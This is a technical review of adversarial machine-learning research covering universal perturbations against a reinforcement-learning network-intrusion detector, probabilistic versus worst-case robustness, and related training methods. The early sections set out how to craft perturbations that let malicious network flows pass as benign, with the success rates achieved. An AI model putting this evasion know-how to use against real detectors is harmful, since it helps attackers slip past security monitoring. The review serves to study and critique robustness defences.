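The sum increases as more weight goes to features with high scores. The entropy $H$ is largest when the weights are equal, and $\tau$ controls how much the entropy counts. Setting the derivative for each weight equal to the same constant gives weights proportional to $e^{s_i/\tau}$, which is the softmax when $\tau=1$. With the three scores above, putting the whole budget on the best feature gives a value of 1, equal weights give 1.10 and the softmax gives 1.41. A smaller $\tau$ would concentrate the budget further.

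This shows that the softmax solves the stated problem, but connecting it to a stronger attack requires two more assumptions. First, Zhang and colleagues approximate $F$ as linear near each flow. If $\bar{g}_i$ is the average slope for feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its entry in the original perturbation, the feature's proper score is $\bar{g}_i v_i$. Second, they replace this score with the Integrated Gradients score, citing completeness.

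Completeness determines only the sum of the scores, so it doesn't guarantee that features would rank the same under a different measure. A feature can raise the "benign" score along the path from the baseline but lower that score when the perturbation moves the feature the other way. Giving such a feature more weight would then weaken the attack. The derivation also leaves out the rescaling to the $L_2$ budget. Under the straight-line approximation, the best perturbation with that budget follows the average slope over the permitted features and needs no softmax.

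The derivation and the formula also differ on features outside the top few. The derivation gives them no weight, but the formula gives them a score of zero, and since $e^0=1$, they get more weight than a selected feature with a negative score.

The attacker can reduce the risk from these gaps by comparing the two perturbations on the training set and returning to the original if the reweighted one fools the detector less often.

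### The detector and the competing attacks

The main target is a detector trained on CICIDS2018, a public collection of labelled network flows. The detector is a deep Q-network (DQN) trained by reinforcement learning, in which it receives a reward for labelling a flow correctly. It estimates the reward for each label and picks the label with the higher estimate. The network has 76 input features scaled to between 0 and 1 and four hidden layers of 64 units each, with about 17,500 parameters in total.

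*A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had used the same design. The reinforcement learning changed the problem little, because the "next state" was another randomly chosen flow and future rewards counted for only a thousandth of their value. The agent therefore learned to classify one flow at a time, much as an ordinary classifier does. The detector had 99.78% accuracy on unaltered test flows.

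The 2026 experiments compare the new attack with five others, which differ in the quantity that the attacker tries to increase:

- **Mean activation.** The perturbation raises the average output of the units in every layer, on the theory that a network can't recognise anything if all its units respond strongly.
- **Size of activation.** This attack follows the same theory but uses the $L_2$ norm of each layer's output.
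- **Change in the third layer.** The perturbation makes the third layer's output as different as possible from its output on the unaltered flow, as measured by cosine similarity.
- **Change in the fourth layer.** This attack applies the same measure one layer later.
- **Correlation with the perturbation.** The attacker feeds the perturbation to the network by itself, as though it were a flow. The aim is a high Pearson correlation between the resulting outputs in the last hidden layer and the outputs for the perturbed flow. A high correlation suggests that the perturbation dominates the prediction.

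The 2025 paper proposed the correlation attack, which was the strongest in its experiments. Zhang and colleagues reported these approximate results at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.04, where the false negative rate is the share of malicious flows that the detector labels benign.

| Attack in the 2025 paper | False negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 90% | 65% |
| Both activation attacks | 75% | 72% |
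| Both layer-change attacks | 45% | 82% |
| Universal attack with cross-entropy loss | 40% | 85% |
| Attacks tailored to each flow | 40% | 85% |

The last row is surprisingly low. Robust accuracy can't exceed universal accuracy, so the best tailored attack must succeed at least as often as the correlation attack. The two tailored attacks in that comparison, single-step FGSM and a repeated version, therefore missed adversarial examples for at least half of the malicious flows, so outperforming them doesn't show that a universal perturbation is close to the worst case.

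### Results on the main detector

In the 2026 experiments, Zhang and colleagues used $L_2$ budgets from 0.04 to 0.15 and averaged each result over 150 runs. A budget of 0.09 would let a single feature move by 9% of its range. At 0.04 all the attacks performed similarly, with a false negative rate of about 20% and accuracy of about 93%.

The new attack then became the most effective, but the correlation attack improved sharply near a budget of 0.09 and matched it. At that budget, both had a false negative rate of 72% and left the detector with 73% accuracy. At larger budgets, the new attack was again the most effective, and its effect levelled off from about 0.13. Its advantage over the strongest alternative therefore depends on the budget and is small or absent over part of the range.

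The two figures at 0.09 also suggest that almost all the errors are malicious flows that pass as benign, as the attacker intends. In the 2025 test set, 38% of the flows were malicious. If the 2026 set has the same mix, missing 72% of the malicious flows lowers accuracy by 27 points, which accounts for the whole drop from near 100%.

Zhang and colleagues also report the F1 score, which falls when missed attacks or false alarms increase. At 0.09, the new attack produced a lower F1 score than the correlation attack, although their false negative rates were equal. The difference must come from more false alarms or more uneven results between runs, and neither helps a malicious flow escape detection. Above 0.13, only the new attack pushed F1 below 0.3. Without false alarms, a score of 0.3 corresponds to a false negative rate of about 82%.

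PX-UAP strengthened the attack by about 10% at budgets from 0.04 to 0.07. Between 0.07 and 0.10 it made little difference, apart from a gain of about 5% near 0.075 for the version that selected the top three features. Above 0.10 it helped again, and selecting three features worked best overall.

### Removing one stage at a time

To find out which stages matter, Zhang and colleagues tested four reduced versions that use an adversarial example directly as the correction, without the gradient of $k^*$. Two versions generate the example with a single-step attack and two with PGD. In each pair, one version makes a single attempt, and the other makes several and keeps the result with the largest $k$.

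At budgets below 0.06, all four versions performed like the full attack, with a false negative rate of about 28%. The full attack did better at larger budgets. Choosing the largest $k$, which is the training method's widest-peak rule, helped the single-step version but added little with PGD, so most of the improvement came with the gradient stage. These four versions can't show whether this is because the stage uses the gradient of a radius.

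### Other detectors, datasets and step sizes

The new attack also beat the correlation attack on two other datasets, although its strength varied widely. The false negative rate reached about 78% on UNSW-NB15 with budgets up to 0.15, but only about 43% on NSL-KDD, even with budgets up to 0.45. The 2025 paper had described NSL-KDD, an old benchmark, as no longer representative of modern networks.

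On CICIDS2018, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three more detectors. One was a larger DQN with six hidden layers of 128 units. The other two kept the original size but used different reinforcement-learning methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C). The new attack beat the correlation attack on all three, and PX-UAP improved on the new attack. The main result is therefore unlikely to depend on a quirk of one trained network.

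They then computed a perturbation for each of the four CICIDS2018 detectors and applied it to the other three, at a budget of 0.15. This imitates an attacker who can't inspect the target but can train a substitute. The perturbations kept a fair amount of their effect, but all four detectors learned from the same dataset, so the test is easier than attacking a detector whose training data the attacker has never seen. The test also covers only the new attack, so it doesn't show whether its perturbations transfer better than those of the correlation attack.

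Zhang and colleagues had used full-length corrections for every attack so that nobody could attribute the results to careful tuning. But a common step size could put an attack that works best with small steps at a disadvantage. As a last check, they therefore tried corrections of length $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon/5$, $\varepsilon/10$ and $\varepsilon/20$, and a schedule that moved from $\varepsilon/5$ to $\varepsilon/20$ over 30 passes.

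The correlation attack worked best at $\varepsilon/10$, and a universal attack without any of the special objectives worked best with the schedule. The new attack did about equally well at $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon/5$, and with either one it beat both alternatives at their best settings. This is stronger evidence for the new attack than the original comparison, although the check didn't include the activation and layer-change attacks.

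## Does a high score on one measure imply a high score on the other?

For random noise that stays within the budget, mean probabilistic robustness (PR) can't be lower than robust accuracy, so a network with high robust accuracy also has high PR. The reverse isn't guaranteed, because a classifier can be right under all but one or two in every 100 million random perturbations and still fail against every attacker.

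### A flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions

Suppose a linear classifier separates cats from dogs in CIFAR-10-sized images, which have $d = 3{,}072$ dimensions. Let $w$ be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing toward the cat side. A cat image $x$ has a margin, or distance from the boundary, of $v = 0.1\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the $L_2$ budget.

A perturbation $\delta$ affects the classification only through $w\cdot\delta$, the distance it moves the image away from the boundary. The attacker chooses $\delta = -\varepsilon w$, which moves the image towards the boundary by the whole budget $\varepsilon$, ten times the distance needed to reach it.

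Now replace the attacker with noise that has the full length $\varepsilon$ but a random direction. To generate it, draw $d$ independent standard normal numbers $z_1, \dots, z_d$ and rescale the list to length $\varepsilon$. The noise has no preferred direction, so we can choose the axes so that $w$ is the first one, which gives

$$w\cdot\delta = \frac{\varepsilon z_1}{\|z\|_2}.$$

In high dimensions $\|z\|_2$ hardly varies and is close to $\sqrt{d}$, here 55.4. The noise therefore typically moves the image by about $\varepsilon/55$ in the direction that matters, less than a fifth of the margin. The probability of an error then follows Robey and colleagues' formula for a flat boundary:

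$$\mathbb{P}\big[w\cdot\delta\le -v\big]\approx\mathbb{P}\Big[z_1\le-\frac{v\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}\Big]=\Phi(-5.54)\approx 1.5\times10^{-8}.$$

(Allowing for the small variation in $\|z\|_2$ lowers this to about $1.4\times10^{-8}$.)

The same perturbation, $-\varepsilon w$, moves every cat with a margin below $\varepsilon$ across the boundary. If half the images are cats and half are dogs, all with the same margin below $\varepsilon$, this perturbation moves the dogs further from the boundary. No single perturbation can move both classes across it, so universal accuracy is exactly 50%. Robust accuracy is 0%, and mean PR is about 99.9999985%.

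An attacker who wants errors in only one direction, such as malicious traffic that passes as benign, succeeds every time. A strong universal attack can therefore exist even when PR is near-perfect, although an attacker who drew shared perturbations at random would need tens of millions of draws to find one that worked.

### Why accurate classifiers end up like this

The example matters more because small margins are not rare. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) explains why a linear classifier can be accurate and resistant to noise but still easy to attack.

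One example uses square images that contain a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount $a$ in the first class and darker by $a$ in the second. A person would tell the classes apart by looking at the line, but a linear classifier can ignore it and classify every image correctly by adding up the brightness of all the pixels.

Each pixel is only weakly informative, and the classifier is accurate because it adds up many of them. Random noise raises some pixels and lowers others, so most of its effect on the total cancels, while an attacker avoids this by shifting every pixel the same way. In this example the attacker needs a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of only $\sqrt{d}\,a$. If $a = 0.1/\sqrt{d}$, that length is 0.1 for images of any size. With 2,500 pixels, random noise has to be at least 15 times as long before it causes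 errors more than 1% of the time.

Fawzi and colleagues compare the average length of the smallest successful attack on linear classifiers in general with the noise length at which 1% of random directions cause errors. The noise length is larger by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. Their bounds place this factor between 17 and 38 in 3,072 dimensions, and it is about 24 in the cat example.

They also prove that training can't remove the weakness if the classes have similar averages. With equally common classes and a boundary through the origin, the average distance to the boundary is at most

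$$\tfrac12\big\|\mathbb{E}[x\mid\text{class }1]-\mathbb{E}[x\mid\text{class }2]\big\|_2+2M\times\text{error rate},$$

where $M$ is the largest length of any input. If the first term is small, a linear classifier can only keep its inputs far from the boundary by making many mistakes.

The two kinds of robustness can nevertheless improve together. Fawzi and colleagues trained several classifiers to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, with every image scaled to length 1. Changing a linear classifier's answer took an attack of average length 0.08, or random noise of length 0.97. A more flexible classifier with a cubic boundary raised these lengths to 0.24 and 2.51, and lowered the test error from 7% to 0.6%. Noise robustness was a fair guide to which classifier was harder to attack, but the noise had to be at least ten times as long as the attack.

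### Curved boundaries

Neural networks' decision boundaries aren't flat. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extend the $\sqrt{d}$ result to boundaries that curve slightly. They also cover attackers who look for the shortest successful perturbation within a random $m$-dimensional subspace. This is an ordinary attack when $m = d$ and a single random direction when $m = 1$.

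The curvature $\kappa$ of the boundary between two classes is defined here using balls that touch the boundary without crossing it. Each boundary point has a largest such ball on each side, and $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the smallest radius among all these balls, so a flat boundary has zero curvature.

Let $r$ be the length of the shortest attack and $r_m$ the length of the shortest attack within the random subspace. If

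$$\kappa\,r\ \le\ \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac{m}{d}$$

for a boundary between two classes (with more classes, every nearby boundary must meet a condition of this form), then with high probability

$$0.875\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac dm}\;r\ \le\ r_m\ \le\ 1.45\sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac dm}\;r.$$

The factors $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ depend on $m$ and on the confidence required. Fawzi and colleagues show that, at the confidence setting they plot, both factors lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once $m$ reaches 250. When $m$ is 1% of $d$, the condition then requires balls with a radius at least roughly 500 times the distance from the input to the boundary.

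The result is much weaker at $m = 1$, the case closest to probabilistic robustness. Even for a flat boundary between two classes and a confidence of only 70%, the factors multiplying $\sqrt{d}$ range from about 0.3 to 33. A better proof wouldn't close this gap, because a random direction may run almost parallel to the boundary and reach it only very far away.

Fawzi and colleagues measured $r_m/r$ on four networks and compared it with $\sqrt{d/m}$. At $m = d/100$, the measured ratio exceeded the prediction by an average of 4% for VGG-19, a large ImageNet network, and 10% for a small CIFAR-10 network. Their table stops at $d/100$, so applying the $\sqrt{d}$ rule for single random directions to real networks is an extrapolation. They couldn't measure $\kappa$ directly, so they plotted two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked nearly flat except where two of them met.

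A model with a high PR can still fail often against a partly free attacker. In the cat example, suppose the attacker is confined to 31 random directions out of 3,072. The shortest successful attack within them is about $\sqrt{3072/31}\approx10$ times the margin, which is the whole budget, so the attacker succeeds about half the time. Access to 1% of the directions therefore raises the error rate from 1.5 in 100 million, the rate under random perturbations, to about 50%.

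### Measurements on 229 networks

The theory shows that the two measures can diverge. To study them in practice, Zhang and colleagues built *PRBench* from 229 networks, covering 13 training methods, seven image datasets and ten architectures. The results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack at 8/255, and PR under uniform noise with radii of 0.03 (the benchmark's label for 8/255), 0.08 and 0.12 per pixel value.

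| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | PR at 0.03 | PR at 0.08 | PR at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 76.19% | 47.07% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 90.92% | 70.48% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 87.75% | 68.27% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 97.89% | 94.85% |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 99.55% | 97.74% | 94.55% |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | 99.63% | 97.86% | 94.72% |
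| Widest peak | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 98.13% | 95.46% |

Noise training adds one random perturbation to each training image. CVaR training, developed by Robey and colleagues, concentrates on the worst losses. TRADES trains on unaltered images but adds a penalty when the network's probabilities change under attack. KL-PGD, which *PRBench* introduces as a diagnostic, trains on adversarial examples chosen to change those probabilities as much as possible, rather than to maximize the loss.

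At a noise radius of 0.03, the ordinary network's PR is almost as high as the PGD-trained network's, although AutoAttack defeats the ordinary network on every image. The gap becomes obvious only when the noise is well above the attack budget of 8/255. It is almost 22 points at 0.08, about two and a half times the budget, and almost 48 points at 0.12. This fits the $\sqrt{d}$ picture, in which noise has to be much larger than an attack to reach the same boundary. But the flat-boundary model can't explain the ordinary network's PR of 47.07% at 0.12, because random noise crosses a single flat boundary less than half the time. At that radius, the errors must come from boundaries that curve around the image or from several boundaries at once.

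Among the four adversarial methods, the networks rank differently on the two measures. The widest-peak network has the lowest robust accuracy and the highest PR at every radius. TRADES has the highest robust accuracy and the lowest PR. The gaps in PR are small, but choosing the network with better robust accuracy can mean choosing the one with lower PR.

The CVaR network also shows how a weak attack can distort the comparison. Its accuracy was 33.45% against 20 steps of PGD but zero against AutoAttack. From the PGD result alone, a reader might conclude that training against bad random draws also protects against attackers.

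### Which images the average includes

*PRBench* leaves out images that the network gets wrong without noise. Its PR figures therefore measure how often a correct answer stays correct when noise is added, not how often the network is right under noise. They are useful for judging stability, but they favour networks that make more mistakes without noise, because those mistakes aren't counted.

In an extreme case, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is right on 10% of the images, and noise never changes its answer, so its PR by this method is 100%. PGD training has a milder form of this effect. The average leaves out the 16% of images that the PGD-trained network gets wrong before noise is added. Those are probably the harder ones, so its average covers an easier set than the ordinary network's.

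Multiplying PR by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images, averaged over the noise, that a network classifies correctly both before and after the noise is added. The next table shows this share for the same networks and for one trained on Gaussian noise, which *PRBench* also tested with uniform noise.

| Training method | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
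| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 88.7% | 78.9% | 61.4% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.2% | 85.7% | 82.9% |
| Widest peak | 86.1% | 84.7% | 82.4% |

These products slightly understate mean PR over all images, because noise occasionally corrects a wrong answer. The error should be small for the PGD-trained network at 0.03, since noise that changes fewer than 1% of its correct answers is unlikely to fix many of its wrong ones.

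The benchmark's own overfitting figures support the adjustment. Zhang and colleagues report that the PGD-trained network's PR at 0.03 is 11.4 points higher on the training images than on the test images. A test figure of 99.63% would put the training figure above 100%, which is impossible, while a test figure of about 83.5% would put it at a plausible level near 95%.

### Does probabilistic robustness come "for free"?

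Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves PR as a by-product of improving robust accuracy. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods targeting PR. The evidence looks strong without the adjustment for clean accuracy, because PGD training beats ordinary, noise and CVaR training at every radius in the first table.

After the adjustment, the answer depends on the size of the noise. At 0.03, the radius the defender trained for, PGD training lowers the share of correct answers from 92.6% without a defence to 83.5%. At 0.12, it raises the share from 44.6% to 79.5%. Training on Gaussian noise does at least as well as PGD training at all three radii and keeps clean accuracy at 93.32%.

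For a large pretrained network, PGD training may not help with noise even at 0.12, because lower clean accuracy can offset the gain in PR. In *PRBench*, ViT-Large, a vision transformer with 307 million parameters, has 98.46% clean accuracy and a PR of 88.07% at 0.12 after ordinary training on CIFAR-10, for a product of 86.7%. The PGD-trained version has 87.85% clean accuracy and a PR of 97.46%, for a product of 85.6%. PGD training does raise accuracy under AutoAttack, from 0% to 43.05%.

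So a defender who needs robust accuracy anyway, and has accepted the loss of clean accuracy, also gets PR, or stability under noise, without giving up anything more. For a defender who cares only about noise, the same training sacrifices clean accuracy, and noise training is often the better choice. Noise training is also ten times faster, taking 3 seconds per pass through the training data compared with 30 for PGD. *PRBench* lists clean accuracy among the advantages of methods that target PR, but its PR figures don't show how much that advantage matters.

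The same choice of images affects the comparison of training methods in *PRBench*, which corrects Robey and colleagues' evaluation by excluding initially misclassified images from tolerance accuracy. At $\rho = 0.01$, the corrected scores are 98.01% for PGD training and 92.56% for CVaR training. Multiplying each score by the method's clean accuracy gives a score over all images, which is slightly higher for CVaR training (83.2%) than for PGD training (82.2%). Ordinary training scores 85.2% over all images, and uniform noise training scores 89.4%.

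The correction therefore reverses the order of the two methods. But it doesn't fully explain the difference from the results of Robey and colleagues, who reported that CVaR training led by about six points on all images. Here it leads by only one. CVaR training is also slow, at 61 seconds per pass, and on this network plain noise training has higher PR at every radius.

### Is the widest-peak method worth its cost?

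In *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, Zhang and colleagues reported that, across 38 networks, the widest-peak method improved PR more than worst-case adversarial training did and reduced generalisation less. The method takes 160 seconds per pass, more than five times as long as PGD training.

*PRBench* gives some support to the training method that searches for wide peaks. The method's PR is higher than that of PGD training by 0.05 points at a perturbation radius of 0.03 and by 0.61 points at 0.12. When all images are counted, the lead grows to between 2.5 and 3 points, mostly because the method keeps more clean accuracy. But KL-PGD achieves nearly the same results or better in 27 seconds per pass, so the search for wide peaks may not be the cause of the gain.

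In the later *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang and colleagues trained another ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the widest-peak method and got less favourable results. At a noise scale of 0.1, its PR was 95.25%, against 95.26% for PGD training. Its clean accuracy was 1.67 points lower than PGD training's, whereas in the earlier comparison it was higher. At a scale of 0.2, its PR was 1.19 points higher. The benefit seems to depend on details of the training, so a user would have to test for it before accepting the extra computation.

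### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

The method that gives that September 2026 paper its title trains on adversarial examples drawn at random, with examples that have a higher loss more likely to appear. Around each image $x$, Zhang and colleagues define a distribution

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x')\ \propto\ \exp\!\big(c_2\,L(x',y)-c_1\|x'-x\|_2^2\big).$$

The first term gives more weight to points where the network's loss is high, and the second gives more weight to points near the original image. Sampling from the resulting distribution starts with an image of pure noise and takes 100 steps of Langevin dynamics, which adds a little random noise before each gradient step. This added noise keeps the process from settling on a single worst point.

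The theoretical case rests on a lower bound for PR under Gaussian noise. Zhang and colleagues write the bound in terms of the divergence between two distributions, but it simplifies to

$$PR(x)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{noise}}[L]}{L_{\min}},$$

where $L_{\min}$ is the lowest loss at any misclassified point. This is Markov's inequality. Every error contributes at least $L_{\min}$ to the average loss, so a low average leaves room for few errors. With cross-entropy loss, a misclassified point gives the true label a probability of at most one half, so $L_{\min}$ is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.1 under noise therefore guarantees a PR of at least 85.6%.

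To raise the bound, the defender has to lower the average loss under Gaussian noise, which training on images with Gaussian noise does directly. Zhang and colleagues instead sample from $p_{\text{adv}}$ and weight each sample in proportion to $e^{-c_2L}$, which exactly cancels the extra probability that $p_{\text{adv}}$ gives to high-loss samples. They prove that with enough samples per image, the resulting gradient converges to the gradient of the average loss under noise, so the exact form of the method trains on noise indirectly.

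In practice, they run a version that draws only one sample per image and compares weights across a batch of different images. With $c_2 = 0.42$, this would push the weights of hard images towards zero, so they replace $c_2$ in the weights with 0.001. Two images whose losses differ by 5 then have weights that differ by only 0.5%. The result is effectively adversarial training with almost equal weights and an unusual attack. They prove that the objective of this version still gives a lower bound on PR, though a looser one.

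The experiments compare it with PGD training and six other defences. The results below are for it and PGD training, with accuracy measured against a 20-step PGD attack. WRN-50-2 is a wider and deeper network than ResNet-18.

| Dataset and network | PGD training: accuracy under PGD | New method: accuracy under PGD | PGD training: PR at 0.2 | New method: PR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 45.80% | 32.53% | 77.03% | 80.62% |
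| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 46.54% | 31.94% | 79.98% | 82.19% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 22.48% | 17.50% | 46.90% | 59.78% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 24.04% | 17.26% | 58.99% | 67.12% |

In all four cases, PR rises while robust accuracy falls by 5 to 15 points. One measure can therefore improve while the other worsens, even when both networks were trained on adversarial examples.

The new method's gains are largest at noise scales far above the usual budget of 8/255. At a scale of 0.1, more than three times that budget, it leads PGD training by at most 1.5 points. At 0.2, it leads the best competing defence in each case by 0.3 to 3.5 points.

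The comparison also depends on clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 trained with the new method has a clean accuracy of 53.54% and a PR of 90.77% at a scale of 0.1. An average over all images is unlikely to be so far above clean accuracy, so the PR figures probably leave out initially misclassified images, as in *PRBench*. Multiplying PR by clean accuracy counts those images as failures. This gives 48.6% for the new method and 48.7% for PGD training, so the new method no longer leads at 0.1. At 0.2 it still leads, with 32.0% against 25.6%.

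Zhang and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the weights. Removing them lowered PR at 0.2 from 67.12% to 63.98% on the larger CIFAR-100 network but made almost no difference on ResNet-18 (59.78% with the weights, 59.83% without). Adding them to ordinary PGD training helped on three of the four combinations and hurt on the fourth. Some of these differences may be variation between training runs, because the table gives no measure of spread and weights that differ by a fraction of a percent seem unlikely to produce a three-point change.

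The method is also slow, taking about seven minutes per pass on one recent graphics processor, or nearly 12 hours for all 100 passes. The comparison leaves out Gaussian noise training, which targets the theoretical objective directly and takes little more computation than ordinary training. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell whether sampling adversarial examples improves probabilistic robustness more than adding noise would.

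## Which perturbation distribution should be assumed?

Every PR figure in the last section came with a type of noise and a radius, because PR is undefined until someone chooses the perturbation distribution ω. Suppose a network labels an image correctly at one point in the budget and wrongly at another. PR is 1 if ω puts all its probability on the first point, 0 if it puts it all on the second, and can take any value in between if ω mixes the two. Zhao therefore defines PR relative to a stated "input model", which is another name for ω.

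### What uniform noise tests

Uniform noise sounds like the neutral choice, since it gives every perturbation in the budget the same weight. In high dimensions, however, almost all of those perturbations are as large as the budget allows. The lecture notes *Introduction to High Dimensional Data* give the reason: shrinking any $d$-dimensional shape by a fraction $s$ multiplies its volume by

$$(1-s)^d\le e^{-sd}.$$

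For a CIFAR-10 image, with $d = 3{,}072$, shrinking the budget's radius by 1% leaves about four parts in 100 trillion of its volume, and shrinking it by 0.1% leaves under 5%. Uniform noise in an $L_2$ ball therefore almost always has a length close to the radius. In an $L_\infty$ budget, the largest entry is almost always close to the limit in magnitude, although a typical entry is only about half that size.

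A PR figure for uniform noise "up to" a budget is thus in effect a figure for noise of one size, but real disturbances may vary much more in size. For an image whose margin from a flat boundary is 4.2% of an $L_2$ budget, about 1% of uniform perturbations cause an error. If the length of the noise is instead equally likely to be anything between zero and the budget, with the direction still random, the failure rate drops roughly eightfold, to about 0.12%.

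### Spread and correlation

Researchers often replace uniform noise with Gaussian noise, or with Laplace noise, which has more values near zero and more extreme ones. The shape of the noise may matter less than its standard deviation. Near a flat boundary, noise affects the prediction only through $w\cdot\delta$, a sum of thousands of small terms. If the noise is independent in every pixel and no small group of pixels dominates the sum, the sum is close to normal whatever the shape of the noise, so the standard deviation per pixel largely determines PR.

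The results in *PRBench*, by Zhang and colleagues, fit this account. At a radius of 0.1, the ordinary ResNet-18 has a PR of 61.65% under uniform noise, 44.2% under Gaussian noise and 43.24% under Laplace noise. At a radius of 0.08, its PR under Gaussian noise is 61.88%, about the same as under uniform noise at 0.1. Much of the gap between noise types therefore seems to come from differences in strength.

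Correlation between pixels can matter far more. For the classifier that adds up the brightness of a whole image, independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the 3,072 numbers typically moves the image about $\sigma$ towards or away from the boundary. If a change in temperature shifts every number by $\sigma$ in the same direction, the image moves about $55\sigma$. An engineer who measured the noise in one pixel at a time could not tell these two cases apart.

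### Rotation, blur and colour

Many real disturbances are not pixel noise. Of the 15 entries in Zhao's table of evaluation methods, 12 use noise within a norm budget, two use changes such as rotation and translation, and one alters characters of text. A rotation has a single parameter, its angle, so an engineer can estimate its distribution from a small record of how far a camera tilts. But even a small rotation can change pixels near an edge by far more than 8/255, so robust accuracy at that budget gives no lower bound on PR under rotation.

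Wang and colleagues tested the same networks on random noise and on natural corruptions at their mildest setting. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, accuracy relative to clean accuracy was 99.66% under a brightness change, 97.31% under JPEG compression, 83.63% when random pixels turned black or white, and 73.65% under motion blur. Uniform noise at 16/255 gave 97.21%, so it is a good guide to accuracy under JPEG compression but a poor one for motion blur. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, uniform noise gave 95.17% and motion blur 33.78%.

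Anyone who wants a defensible ω therefore has to measure the disturbances. A camera maker can photograph a fixed scene many times and use the differences between frames to estimate how much the noise varies, how it depends on brightness and how it correlates between pixels. Vehicle logs can provide the distribution of tilt and speed, and weather records can provide the frequency of fog. Reliability engineers already compile operational profiles, which describe how often a system receives each kind of input. Zhao cites work that estimates such a profile from data after dividing the input space into regions.

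Such evidence goes out of date when the camera moves to a new site or its lens ages. Wang and colleagues think it is often infeasible to get a justified distribution, and they propose a measure that doesn't need one.

### Taking the lowest value over a set

Their measure is non-parametric PR. The assessor chooses a set $\mathcal{P}$ of admissible distributions, all within the budget, and takes the lowest PR that any of them gives:

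$$\text{non-parametric } PR(x)=\inf_{\omega\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[h(x+\delta)=y\big].$$

For a whole classifier, the result depends on whether the distribution may change with the input. Writing $PR_\omega(x)$ for the PR of $x$ under ω, Wang and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\omega}PR_\omega(x)\Big]\ \le\ \inf_{\omega}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[PR_\omega(x)\big].$$

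The left-hand side uses the worst distribution for each input, while the right-hand side uses a single worst distribution for all inputs. That shared distribution is also one of the choices for each input, so the left-hand side can't be higher.

They also prove that, for every ω in the set,

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{non-parametric } PR\ \le\ \text{mean } PR_\omega.$$

The right-hand inequality holds because a minimum can't exceed any member of the set. The left-hand one extends the first section's result that robust accuracy can't exceed mean PR under any distribution within the budget. The measure equals robust accuracy if $\mathcal{P}$ contains every input-dependent distribution, including those that put all their probability on a single point, because a distribution that puts it all on an adversarial example gives a PR of 0. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains only uniform noise, the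 measure is ordinary PR.

The assessor therefore still has to make a choice, but now chooses $\mathcal{P}$. The four inputs and five perturbations from the first section show how much depends on this choice. The assessor could limit how much probability a distribution may give to any one perturbation.

| Most probability allowed on one perturbation | One distribution for all inputs | A separate distribution for each input |
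|---|---|---|
| 20% (uniform only) | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 65% | 60% |
| 100% | 50% | 25% |

The last row contains universal accuracy and robust accuracy. The middle row lets any perturbation be up to twice as likely as under uniform noise. When each input has its own distribution, the value in this row is 60%, which is exactly one minus the average CVaR of the right-or-wrong loss at $\rho = 0.5$. CVaR is therefore a worst case over distributions that make no perturbation more than $1/\rho$ times as likely as under uniform noise. Engineers can at least debate whether such a limit is reasonable, because it has a concrete meaning.

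### How the estimator works

Nobody can search every distribution, so Wang and colleagues search Gaussian mixtures. A mixture has $K$ components, each a Gaussian cloud with its own mean and covariance, and a weight for each component that gives the probability of drawing from it. A covariance matrix for all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would have about 9.4 million entries, so they draw a shorter list $z$, of 128 or 256 numbers, and enlarge it:

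$$z\sim\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_k,\Sigma_k),\qquad \delta=\varepsilon\tanh\big(\mathcal{U}(z)\big).$$

The up-sampler $\mathcal{U}$ turns $z$ into a full-sized pattern by bicubic interpolation, which makes neighbouring pixels vary smoothly. The tanh function keeps each entry inside the $L_\infty$ budget.

A small neural network sets the weights, means and covariances. Depending on the version, it uses features of the image, the true label, both or neither. Training leaves the classifier unchanged and adjusts the mixture to minimise

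$$\ln\big(1+e^{\,m+1}\big),$$

where $m$ is the true label's logit minus the highest wrong logit. Lowering this loss moves the noise towards errors. Choosing one component at random would block the gradient, so during training a weighted blend of the components replaces the choice, and the blend gradually sharpens until one component dominates each draw. After 50 passes through the correctly classified training images, the researchers draw fresh perturbations for the correctly classified test images and count the errors.

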